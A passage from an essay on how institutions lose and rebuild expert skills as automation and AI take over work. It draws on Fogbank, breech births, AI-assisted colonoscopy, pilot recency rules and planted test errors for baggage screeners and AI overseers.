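Breech birth shows how the same reasoning can go wrong. The skill of delivering breech babies vaginally remains useful, although after 2000 it was easy to conclude that caesareans had made it unnecessary. Some babies arrive too quickly for surgery, sometimes before anyone has noticed that they are breech, and some women still want the choice of a vaginal birth. Jennewein and colleagues argue that every obstetrician should be able to handle such a birth, even in hospitals that do not offer it routinely.

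Chehade's example also concerns skill at a task. Keyhole surgery can replace open surgery because it achieves the same result for the patient, and surgeons can check that it does. To decide that a replacement is good enough, someone has to judge whether the results that improved are the ones that matter. An institution could safely lose many task skills if it kept the ability to make that judgment.

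### Who notices that a skill is missing

People rebuilt skills in these cases because something made the lack of them obvious. NNSA had a delivery date for a warhead that needed Fogbank. Airlines had seats to fill and pilots whose qualifications had lapsed. AccComp's balance sheets did not match. Women asked for breech births that hospitals could not provide, and some looked for a hospital elsewhere.

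An organization may discover that it has lost expertise when it can't fill an order or misses a deadline. A health service whose staff had lost the ability to judge measures such as its detection rate would get no such warning, because nobody orders that kind of judgment and clinics can meet their deadlines without it. The service might never start rebuilding the ability, even if it had the money, the teachers and 20 years to do it.

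The time needed to rebuild therefore includes the years before anyone realises the skill has gone as well as the years of training afterwards. The historical cases are mostly evidence about the training. With Fogbank there was almost no delay in noticing, because NNSA identified the risk in the year the programme started, and recovery still took eight years. When a measure has failed, noticing the loss could take longer than the retraining, with no natural upper limit.

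This makes prevention more valuable than the rebuilding times alone would suggest. An institution that keeps a skill in practice keeps people who can warn that something is wrong, while one that plans to rebuild it when needed relies on a warning from somewhere else. Three fairly practical ways to maintain skills are to make people work without AI from time to time, require recent experience, and plant errors to see whether anyone catches them.

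### Sessions without AI

After the Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, several doctors proposed regular practice with the software off. In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande and colleagues suggest periods of routine work or simulation without AI, and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov want similar sessions for trainees, structured tests of competence, and teaching about the flat growths that software may miss. They also warn that professional societies are writing training guidelines based on little evidence.

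Neither letter tests whether such sessions work. Research on skill retention gives some reason to expect they would, since even occasional practice slows forgetting. The colonoscopy studies are mixed. The Polish and Japanese doctors both kept doing some procedures without the software, but only the Polish doctors' unaided detection fell. If that fall was real, switching the software off now and then was not enough to prevent it.

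Having doctors practice without CADe seems to do little direct harm to patients. In the pooled trials, CADe raised the adenoma detection rate by eight percentage points. If a clinic switched it off for 100 of its 1,000 colonoscopies a year, about eight patients with an adenoma would be told that they had none. Most of those adenomas would probably be tiny. Practice on recorded procedures would avoid this harm, but it would take up doctors' time.

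Audits need more data than their advocates may realise. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, a clinic would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the fall and another 820 after it. A doctor who did 100 a year without AI would need more than eight years to complete each set. Ten such doctors together would need about ten months, so audits can detect a decline across a department much sooner than they can identify a particular doctor who needs help.

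Managers would also have to make sure people worked unaided, which Shen and Tamkin found difficult even in an experiment. Switching off software in an examination room is easier than keeping an office worker away from a chatbot on her phone.

### Recent-practice rules

Aviation makes recent practice a condition of working. Under American rules, an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and three landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. A pilot who falls short must make them in a simulator or under supervision, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. European rules also require three take-offs, approaches and landings in 90 days. Because the requirement is based on time, pilots have to practise even if nobody has noticed their skills declining.

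Haslbeck and Hoermann's study supports the principle but suggests that the required minimum is low. Its long-haul pilots were working pilots, so they had presumably met the requirement, but they still flew less precisely than their short-haul colleagues.

The count of landings is itself a proxy for skill. A pilot can log a landing with very little manual flying by leaving the autopilot on until shortly before touchdown. The rule also does not maintain skills it does not count, such as navigating without the computer. To protect that skill, regulators would have to require it separately, and each new requirement adds to what airlines spend on simulator time and on wages for crews and instructors.

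A profession can copy the rule only if it has enough work to share out. The British breech researchers' similar requirement of three births in the past year would limit the team to a handful of people in many hospitals. In an office where AI does nearly all the work, managers would have to reserve real cases for people or write artificial ones. They would also have to decide which skills to protect, and that is hard to do well once nobody remembers what the work involved.

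### Planted errors

Airports test baggage screeners during their daily work. Software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag. If the screener reports it, the software shows that the threat was fake and records a success. Otherwise, it records a miss. Supervisors can therefore continually measure how well screeners detect threats without waiting for a real bomb.

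Planted errors may also help overseers stay attentive. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. People who rarely find anything give up searching sooner. This is a particular danger for people overseeing AI as it improves, because its mistakes become rarer.

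Suppose a hospital's AI makes 10 serious errors in 1,000 cases. If the hospital adds 40 cases with planted errors, the reviewer has 4 per cent more cases to examine, and the share of cases with an error rises from 1 per cent to about 5 per cent. A reviewer who catches 28 of the planted errors has a measured catch rate of 70 per cent, but with so few planted errors the true rate could be from about 55 to 82 per cent.

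Planting errors also has less visible drawbacks. People who expect more errors raise more false alarms, and each takes time to investigate. In a clinic, staff must remove every planted error before it affects a patient's treatment, because one that slipped through could do serious harm. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors by their style, which would raise their scores without making them better at catching genuine mistakes, so the designers have to keep changing the errors.

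Planting a gun or tumour for staff to find tests only their skill at checking. To test whether they can judge the measure itself, an institution would have to plant a failed target. A hospital could take a measure that failed elsewhere, change the names, and include it among the reports that its quality committee reads each year. The 48-hour appointment target would be an easy case, and the number of extra heartbeats after a heart attack would be a harder one. If the committee praised the figures, the hospital would know that it needed to rebuild this skill, perhaps while it still employed someone who could teach it.
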